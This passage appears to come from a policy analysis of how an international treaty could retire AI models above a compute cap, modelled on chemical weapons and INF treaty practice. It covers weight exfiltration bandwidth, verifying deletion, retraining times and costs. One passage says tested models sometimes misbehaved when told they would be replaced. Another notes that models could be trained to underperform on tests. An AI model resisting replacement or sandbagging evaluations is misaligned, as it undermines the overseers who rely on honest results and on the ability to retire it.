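Even the unit of computation needs a careful definition. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total in whatever format the developer used. Most large models are trained mainly at 16 or 8 bits, so a developer could argue that Miotti's definition leaves out most of the computation used in training. Drafters could easily fix this in the text, but they would have to do so before the lists are due.

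### Declaring it

Both drafts require states to declare their hardware but not their models. Miotti would have states report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are. Scher and colleagues would give them 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and would require an update every 90 days.

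In some ways such a list would be easier to draw up than a chemical declaration. A few dozen developers trained nearly all the models above the cap, and each has records of its models and the compute used to train them. Outsiders can confidently estimate the compute for only some models, because many companies do not publish it. A declared compute figure could serve the same purpose as the nominal weight of agent in the chemical declarations, which was accurate enough to put an item on the list. An owner could declare a model's hash without revealing how the model works, so the secrecy objection that helped keep warheads out of the INF Treaty would not apply.

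The INF memorandum listed six missiles at Zasimovichi, and that figure stayed correct until one was moved. A similar count of a popular model's copies would be out of date within the hour, because the company offering it runs many at once, often in several data centres, and starts and stops them as demand changes. It would make more sense to declare every place where the weights are stored and every organisation that has had them.

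The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both sides to declare past shipments, and a similar rule would help inspectors trace copies of a model's weights. If a developer and a cloud company each had to declare the weights they had sent to or received from each other, inspectors could look for transfers that appeared on only one list. They would still miss any transfer that both companies hid.

### Freezing it

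A possessor state had to leave its chemical weapons where they were until it removed them for destruction. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a similar approach for AI, using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and then watching that data centre closely. They suggest this as a way to monitor everything a model does, which is otherwise difficult because inspectors would have to know about every running copy.

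Inspectors at a data centre could look for flows of data large enough to carry the weights, much as those at Votkinsk looked for vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Scher and Thiergart discuss dividing chips into groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry the text of questions and answers but could not support a large training run spread over many groups. It would also slow down anyone who tried to send the weights out. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits:

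at 25 gigabits a second: 8 × 10^12 ÷ (25 × 10^9) = 320 seconds

at 10 megabits a second: 8 × 10^12 ÷ (10 × 10^6) = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

An inspector would probably miss a five-minute transfer on a busy network but would have a fair chance of noticing one that filled the only connection for nine days. Guards would also have to search people for portable drives.

A freeze also doesn't cover copies made before it begins, and Barnett points out that someone may have taken the weights before surveillance started. Chemical weapons could be moved early too, but moving hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent takes lorries and drivers, and some of the drivers may talk. If an agreement retired closed models but exempted open-weight ones because nobody could recall them, a developer who faced the loss of a valuable model could publish its weights before the deadline to qualify for the exemption.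 Negotiators would need to ban publication from the day they announced the talks, or at least refuse the exemption to any model published after that day.

Scher and colleagues' limit on post-training would keep owners from improving old models much, as the chemical freeze did for weapons, but it covers only changes to the weights. People can also get more out of a model by writing better instructions for it, connecting it to other software or letting it work on a problem for longer. Barnett warns that running some models for longer might be enough to make them dangerously capable. A model with frozen weights could therefore keep becoming more useful and more dangerous for years, whereas nerve agent shells deteriorated in storage.

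### Deleting it

The deletion itself is the easiest step. A technician can overwrite the files or put the drives through a shredder.

Regulators have already made companies delete trained models on a small scale. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with customers' pictures. In 2022 the commission obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023 it obtained another against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters.

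These orders are more helpful on derived models than on verification. Everalbum had to delete anything it had developed even partly from the pictures, which a single company can usually trace from its own records. To verify the deletion, the commission relied mainly on the company's written confirmation and the threat of penalties if that confirmation was false. That is reasonable for a domestic firm whose models are of little interest to anyone else. It would not satisfy a rival government, which could not punish the company and would suspect the company's own government of wanting to keep a copy.

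### Confirming that no copy remains

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and thinks a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted a model even if it had. This is partly because developers normally train a model by running many copies of the weights on different chips at once and saving numerous checkpoints, so the copies are scattered before anyone has used the finished model. Tamper-proof records of the training would help, but Barnett notes that someone might still extract the weights from the hardware. This would be much easier for the developer, who controls the building and the machines, than for an outside thief.

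If OPCW inspectors overlooked one rocket in a thousand, the owner had still lost 99.9 per cent of its stock. Now suppose that an honest company has 1,000 copies of a model and that its staff have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance that they get them all is:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

They would leave at least one copy behind nearly two times in three. The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the others, which is not quite realistic, but the problem remains with better numbers. It also assumes that the company is trying to delete every copy. A company or government that wanted to cheat would keep one copy on purpose, and inspectors who watched it carefully delete the other 999 would learn nothing about the one it kept.

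Inspectors could not prove that every banned weapon had been destroyed under the Chemical Weapons Convention or the INF Treaty, and the same would be true of copies of a model's weights. Hidden weights would also be harder to detect. Nerve agent left traces in Syria, and Russia had to fly its forbidden missile to test it, but weights on a drive in a safe give off no chemicals, need no testing, and remain usable without maintenance.

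Germs are a closer comparison to trained models than chemicals are, because a vial of live bacteria can regrow a stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave its members nine months to destroy any biological weapons they had, but provided no inspectors to check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly went on developing them, and that the world learned of it from defectors. The paper concludes that any AI agreement would need effective verification. The Soviet case also suggests that evidence of a hidden model would come from insiders.

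Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for large-scale AI, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They consider it unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A secret training run needs a large staff, any of whom might come forward, but one or two people could hide a drive containing a trained model. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, which might persuade one of those two to come forward, but an inspectorate could not count on it.

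Challenge inspections would not fill the gap. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to send them, far sooner than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to the inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country monitor the other with its own intelligence services. Even if nobody could veto an inspection, inspectors would need to know where to go, and a drive holding a copy of the model could be kept anywhere.

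Inspectors could confirm only that a company has closed its service, that the declared data centres no longer run the model, and that staff have deleted the listed copies. These steps would be worthwhile because they would end nearly all public use of a closed model and make any surviving copy contraband that its owner could not openly sell or mention. But a rival government could still believe that the model existed.

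### Removing the chips and services instead

The INF Treaty eliminated missiles but left their warheads. An agreement modelled on it would focus less on a model's weights than on what makes them usable, which is the chips that run the model and the service through which people reach it.

MIRI recommends controlling hardware because software is much harder to monitor, while most AI chips pass through a few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares hardware controls with the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. The comparison fits new models better than old ones. Precursor controls make it hard to produce more chemical agent, but they do not destroy existing stockpiles. Similarly, a limit on new chips would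 not stop anyone from running an old model on chips they already have.

An agreement that covers old models would have to govern the chips in use. Scher and colleagues propose moving every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites and keeping chips switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use. They also considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would give much more warning of any attempt to restart because a violator would first have to build a chip industry. They decided that the extra warning did not clearly justify losing the chips' other uses.

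The public service is the easiest part to remove and to check. A model that millions of people use has a website and an API, and a foreign government can check whether they still offer the model without sending anyone abroad. The company might bring the same model back under another name, but people who knew the original well could probably recognise it from its answers.

This approach would miss small clusters. A terabyte of weights just fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so the threshold of 16 that Scher and colleagues chose to prevent secret training would let someone run a leading open model without monitoring. They want to allow this, but a plan to retire models would need a much lower threshold.

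Lowering that threshold would be difficult. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Someone running a retired model on a dozen chips would be using about a hundredth as many.

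How much this matters depends on the danger. A dozen chips can run only a limited number of copies and serve a limited number of users at once. Monitoring the large data centres would therefore prevent most attempts to have thousands of copies of a model work together on AI research, and Barnett accepts that dangerous uses may need large clusters. But a single small cluster is enough to run a model that could tell one person how to make a biological weapon. Anyone who has the weights and can find a dozen chips could easily run the model, whereas a warhead is hard to use without its missile.

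Open-weight models would be the hardest to retire and, unlike the old chemical stockpiles, would be slow to become obsolete under a cap on training. Normally, the copies in circulation matter less each year as better models replace them. A cap would stop that process, so the open models that existed when it took effect might remain among the most capable that anyone could get.

### What arms-control scholars say of the comparison

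Hatz's review finds that many writers object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies develop it, and software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it can show that an old method would fail. The review also reports that published model weights have no close nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware, which bears directly on retirement.

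*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most encouraging assessment. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which Baker takes to include the INF Treaty's, and concluded that with enough preparation the main problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those states had already managed. The INF record is a little less clean, because inspectors never found the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, although it is arguable whether those missiles broke the treaty. More importantly, Baker's conclusion applies to rules on training with very large numbers of specialised chips, so it offers little reassurance about confirming that a file has been deleted.

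Hatz also cites a study of the INF Treaty that stresses "distinguishability", the ability to tell a permitted system from a forbidden one. At Votkinsk the Americans used an X-ray machine to do this. For AI, it would mean telling whether a chip was running a permitted model or a retired one. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a trusted data centre repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They add that building a data centre both sides trusted would be difficult.

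*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that governments gave up little by renouncing chemical and biological weapons, which were unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones. AI is valuable to both armies and businesses, and the paper argues that either military or commercial competition would drive its development even if governments could restrain the other. This difference in motive probably matters more than any difference in inspection methods, because leniency towards states that were late in destroying their weapons worked only when those states wanted to finish.

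Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used an Uppsala University database to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties carried out the inspections themselves 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about 47 per cent of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. They therefore recommend a new AI inspectorate that would monitor computing continuously and automatically send inspectors when chip use looked unusual, so no government would have to accuse another. That would be a real improvement on a challenge procedure that nobody has used, but it would not detect a stored copy of a model that nobody is running.

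The study lists three points where the comparison with arms control fails. One is dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous rather than check whether a substance is present. A compute cap avoids some of this, because inspectors would only have to check whether training a model took more than 10^24 FLOP. But a cap would also require retiring useful models, whose users would object.

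Pay could also make it hard to recruit inspectors. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years. The On-Site Inspection Agency recruited some of its inspectors from the missile units that the INF Treaty was abolishing. An AI inspectorate could try to recruit from the teams whose models it was retiring, but those engineers, unlike the missile crews, would have much better offers.

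The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection rules still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months. This matters less for retirement alone, since a model on a closed list stays the same while inspectors deal with it. But as chips gain memory, the cluster needed to run a retired model will shrink, and within a few years it could fall below a threshold it once exceeded.

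## A retirement timetable for AI models, worked through with numbers

Suppose that the United States, China and most other countries agree to a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, and that owners must begin retiring every existing model above it on 1 January 2027. No government has proposed this. It amounts to Miotti's ban on possession with a schedule added, and we can first try the schedule from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

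### How many models there are

Scher and colleagues' count of 50 to 100 models above the cap dates from mid-2025, and newer published figures use other thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute, had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about the same time. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

The number above 10^24 at the start of 2027 therefore has to be an estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable new models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5, or 85 in all. Take 75 as the midpoint of the mid-2025 count, and assume that developers kept releasing notable models at that rate and that all of them exceeded the cap:

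75 + (1.5 years × 85 a year) ≈ 200 models

The figure of 200 includes some models too small to exceed the cap, but omits many above it that are not notable enough for such lists. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and classed only 156 as notable. It also counts a model and its later variants once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share an entry. A treaty that counted every variant separately would have a far longer list.

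The rest of the example assumes 200 models, split roughly in line with Stanford's figures: 120 American, 70 Chinese and 10 from elsewhere. Developers would add perhaps another 85 during each year of negotiation.

### Per cent of what?

If each country had to retire the same percentages of its models as the Chemical Weapons Convention required for the most dangerous weapons, the schedule would look like this, with part-models rounded up:

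| Deadline | Share retired | American models left | Chinese models left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 0% | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 January 2030 | 1% | 118 | 69 | 49 |
| 1 January 2032 | 20% | 96 | 56 | 40 |
| 1 January 2034 | 45% | 66 | 38 | 28 |
| 1 January 2037 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A percentage has to be measured in some unit, and the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention used several. In the treaty text that FAS hosts, the less dangerous agents are measured by weight, empty munitions by the volume they could hold, and other equipment by the number of items. Each of these units is a fair guide to how much military value the owner is giving up, but there is no equally good unit for AI models.

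The number of models is the easiest measure to check but also the easiest to exploit, because an owner would start by retiring models that hardly anyone uses, such as the original GPT-4 of 2023. The United States could probably retire 54 of its 120 models by 2034 without closing any popular service.

Counting users would prevent this, because the obsolete models together have fewer than 20 per cent of users. But one person may use several models, and nobody knows how many people run an open-weight model on their own machines. A user count would therefore miss much of China's share, because most of the Chinese models in Epoch AI's table of leading models to December 2025 have open weights, while most of the American ones are available only through their developers' services. Exempting open-weight models would similarly remove much of China's list and little of America's. A user count would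 also heavily affect people in third countries, who use American and Chinese models but have no say in which ones close first.

Chips in use are easier to inspect, but they aren't tied to a model. A company that closes one model can put the same chips to work on another within minutes, so only chips taken out of service altogether could count, and removing them would penalise permitted uses. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a treaty would have to calculate its percentages from the total on a fixed starting date. The chips and the models also often have different owners. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that five large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold about 71 per cent.

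Training compute would produce the strangest results, although it looks like the closest match to tonnes of agent. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and one of those 25, xAI's Grok-3, accounts for about 41 per cent of the American total. If the treaty covered only those models, the United States could meet both the 1 per cent and the 20 per cent steps by deleting only Grok-3, which dates from early 2025. Compute is also a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI's speculative estimates give Grok 4 more than seven times the training compute of GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

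The two countries would have good reason to argue about the unit:

| Unit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025, as a share of the three countries' total | 59% | 35% |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | 79% | 12% |
| Training compute of those models, where estimated | 90% | 7% |
| Computing power of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% |

The first row comes from Stanford HAI's figures, the next two from a tally of Epoch AI's list, and the last from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If each country gave up the same percentage of what it had, the United States would retire 1.7 models for every Chinese one, but would switch off five times as much computing power, or give up 13 times as much training. American negotiators would presumably prefer to count models, and Chinese negotiators to use one of the other measures.

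Negotiators could avoid the argument over units by naming each model and giving it a retirement date, as the Washington Naval Treaty named the ships to be scrapped. A list of 200 models is short enough to do this, though the negotiators would still have to agree on the order of retirement.

### What levelling out would ask of the leader

In the schedule above, the gap between the two countries shrinks from 50 models to 28 in seven years. A rival government would care much more about the best model the other side still runs. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. If both countries retired their oldest models first, the American lead could remain intact until the last deadline.

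To level out by ability, the owners would have to start with the newest models. The United States would first retire everything it had released in roughly the past seven months, which would bring its best remaining model down to the level of China's best. On Epoch AI's projection, about 20 models above 10^26 FLOP would appear during 2026. Assume that all of them were American and that they came out evenly over the year:

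20 models × 7/12 ≈ 12 models

China would retire nothing at this stage. Twelve models are only a tenth of the American list, but they would probably bring in most of their owners' revenue.

In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to scrap more than two missiles for every American one, but both sides were due to reach zero within three years and could watch each other do it. If the leader in AI gave up its advantage in the first year of a ten-year schedule, it would have to trust the follower for the other nine. A long timetable therefore makes levelling out harder to accept, although the chemical treaty included both.

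Another way to bring the two countries level would be to bar both from running any model that scored above an agreed mark, and to lower the mark every few months. Negotiators would not have to argue over counting, but an owner could train a model to do badly on the tests. The scores are also too imprecise. In Epoch AI's index, the uncertainty range for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025 was about eight points wide, while its lead over Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese model, was seven points.

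### Minutes to copy, days to rebuild

The four hours' notice that inspectors received before each shipment of chemical weapons was reasonable for a lorry full of rockets. A terabyte of weights can leave much faster over a connection of 10 gigabits a second:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

An owner could send out 18 copies of the model, one after another, during the notice period. Advance notice would work only if the weights could already leave only over a slow connection. At 10 megabits a second, for example, less than 2 per cent of the model could be sent in four hours.

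An owner that had honestly deleted every copy could also train the model again. Assume that it kept the training data and code, that it has 100,000 H100 chips, and that each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its top speed at 8-bit precision. To repeat a run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could in principle do the job in under two days. Faults and later stages of training would add time, probably weeks rather than years.

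The chemical treaty's phrase "essentially irreversible" is therefore hard to apply to the deletion of a model while the owner still has the chips. The cap on training and the inspectors who enforce it would have to stop the owner from rebuilding the model. If the owner left the agreement, deletion would have given the other members very little warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre. The notice is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. A departing member with chips already installed could begin retraining on the day the notice expired and finish that month.

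### Better methods under the same cap

Owners could also replace a retired model without breaking the cap, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. A model that took C FLOP to train can then be matched under the cap after:

years = log(C ÷ 10^24) ÷ log(r)

For a model of 10^26 FLOP, C ÷ 10^24 is 100. If r is 3, a threefold fall each year, the answer is log(100) ÷ log(3), or 4.2 years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60, and Epoch AI cites a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

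| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to match a 10^25 model | Years to match a 10^26 model | Years to match a 5 × 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The last column is for the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's.

On Barnett's range, developers could match a 10^26 model under the cap after 1.1 to 4.2 years. By then the chemical schedule would have required owners to retire at most 1 per cent of their models. Owners would retire the other 99 per cent when the agreement already permitted new models just as capable, so the later deadlines would do little to limit what AI could do.

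Released models give some idea of how fast this happens. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index when it appeared in March 2023. Less than three years later, in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored much higher, at 145, with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth as much. This comparison slightly overstates the gain from newer training methods, because Kimi K2 Thinking also uses more computation for each answer.

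Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If other progress continued at threefold a year, one more discovery of that size would shorten the wait for a 10^26 model from 4.2 years to 2.4.

These figures assume that research goes on as before. A cap might slow it somewhat, since developers test many ideas in large training runs, but Finke expects better algorithms and data to keep improving AI under a cap, and Barnett thinks that governments would need some limits on research to restrain progress for more than a few months. The formula gives a target for those limits. To keep a 10^26 model out of reach for a whole ten-year timetable, the yearly fall in compute would have to stay below:

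100^(1/10) ≈ 1.6-fold

That is slower than the lowest estimate in the table. A three-year timetable could work with progress of up to 4.6-fold a year. If, for illustration, research limits held progress to 1.2-fold a year, matching the model would take 25 years.

Scher and colleagues think such limits are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could track and interview them. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems can do the research. This is already a practical concern because OpenAI researchers' spending on AI coding agents has recently doubled about once a month, according to Epoch AI. People would therefore use models on the retirement list to help make the list obsolete, and a slow timetable would leave the best of those models in service longest.

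Negotiators could instead lower the cap every year to keep pace with better methods, but it would soon become absurdly low. At a threefold reduction each year, the cap after ten years would be about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in under five hours. Setting the first cap lower would give some extra time, but only one year for each factor of three at that pace.

### The bill

Destroying the files would cost almost nothing by treaty standards. The figures below are rough guesses, meant only to show which items matter:

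| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and deleting copies | Five engineers for two weeks per model, 200 models, $1 million per engineer per year | $40 million |
| Inspecting sites | 100 closed models, five sites each, ten inspectors for two weeks, $300,000 per inspector per year | $60 million |
| Watching data centres | 100 sites, 30 inspectors each, $300,000 per inspector per year | $900 million a year |
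| Training a replacement at the cap | 278,000 hours on H100s at $2.50 an hour | $0.7 million |

As with the INF Treaty, watching for new production would take far more inspectors than witnessing the destruction. Most of the $900 million a year is the cost of enforcing the cap, which governments would have to pay even if they let old models run. The total is also small by the industry's standards. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so $900 million would have covered about eight days of that spending.

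Owners would also lose what they had spent on training. At the same rental price, a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. The rental price seems about right, because it gives $24 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI quotes Anthropic as suggesting "a few tens of millions". The industry could absorb the loss, especially as most of these models would have been superseded within a year or two.

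The biggest drawback of retirement would be worse service for customers afterwards. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, exceeded the cap about fourfold. If the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling threefold each year, a developer could train its equal for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. That is still just above the cap, so the best new model allowed would be slightly weaker. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, so on these assumptions retirement would set users back about 20 months.

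Someone who uses AI to draft letters might hardly notice, but a company that had built its software around agents able to work alone for a day would notice immediately, and so would its customers. There is no good way to estimate the cost to AI users, but it could exceed everything in the table without being a large fraction of what people spend on AI. If it equaled a tenth of Anthropic's yearly computing costs, it would be about $4 billion a year for that company's customers alone.

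The loss also grows the longer governments wait. The chemical stockpiles became less useful to their owners with each year of delay, whereas the 20-month setback would affect more people doing more important work each year. Barnett also expects restraint to become politically harder as economies, armed forces and private lives come to depend on AI.

### What happened when companies retired models themselves

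Companies already retire models regularly, usually because newer ones are better or cheaper to run. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 38 times the hypothetical cap.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users were angry, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they were attached to its warmer style and felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, though developers could still use it through the API. By then, the company said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had reported 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so that could have been several hundred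 thousand people. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Most users moved to the newer models, and those who objected most strongly were a small minority, so this does not show that the public would block every retirement. But the objectors were being offered a replacement that was free, immediate and better on most tests. Under a treaty the replacement would be worse, and everyone who relied on the retired model would have a reason to complain, including businesses with lobbyists. The two withdrawals also suggest that notice helps, and that waiting until most users have left helps even more. A treaty could encourage this by closing a listed model to new customers a year before its retirement date.

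OpenAI could restore GPT-4o so quickly because it still had the weights and the chips. In November 2025 Anthropic made this kind of reversibility a policy, promising to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, models in tests had sometimes misbehaved when told they would be replaced, and the models' own interests might matter. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models.

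When AI companies speak of retiring a model, they normally mean closing the service, and at least one company, Anthropic, has promised not to delete the model. A treaty that required deletion would force Anthropic to break that promise. Negotiators might settle for sealed storage, with the weights encrypted and the key split between the two governments so that neither could open the file alone. This would keep the models for research and make the agreement easier to reverse if it proved to be a mistake, but it would not address copies made before the weights were sealed.

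### Three years or ten

The slow start of the chemical schedule would serve no purpose here, since model owners have no destruction plants to build. To retire 200 models in three years, owners would have to retire five or six a month, and inspectors could probably keep up with that. The only good reason for a longer schedule is to give users time to adjust.

Under a timetable modelled on the INF Treaty, owners might stop copying, publishing and further training the listed models on the first day. They would submit their lists within 120 days, the time Scher and colleagues allow for registering chips. Within six months, American companies would shut down the dozen or so models that put them ahead. Both countries would then work backwards from the newest models to the oldest, so that half of the list is gone after 18 months and the rest after 36.

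Either timetable could fail, and inspectors would need to look for different signs in each case:

| Timetable | How it could fail | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Customers cannot switch in time, so governments grant exemptions | A rush of requests before each deadline, and "temporary" licences that governments renew |
| Three years | The follower stops once the leader has given up its advantage | Listed models still answering questions after their dates |
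| Three years | Owners hide copies because they expect the agreement to collapse | Insiders, or a "new" service whose answers match those of a retired model |
| Ten years | New models under the cap match the retired ones | Yearly tests of models trained just below the cap |
| Ten years | Owners leave popular models until last, then ask for extensions | The share of users still on listed models at each step |
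| Ten years | A later government loses interest | Falling inspection budgets and no plan for the next step |

The short timetable's failures are more dangerous, because a government that discovered cheating in the first year might abandon the agreement at once. But most of them would show up early, when the other side could still respond. The long timetable could fail even if every owner met every deadline, because better training methods could make the list irrelevant.

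For that reason three years looks like the better choice, though this depends on how fast research reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If that compute falls threefold each year, owners would delete the last model about 14 months before anyone could match a 10^26 model under the cap. If it falls 60-fold each year, developers would match such a model almost two years before the deadline.
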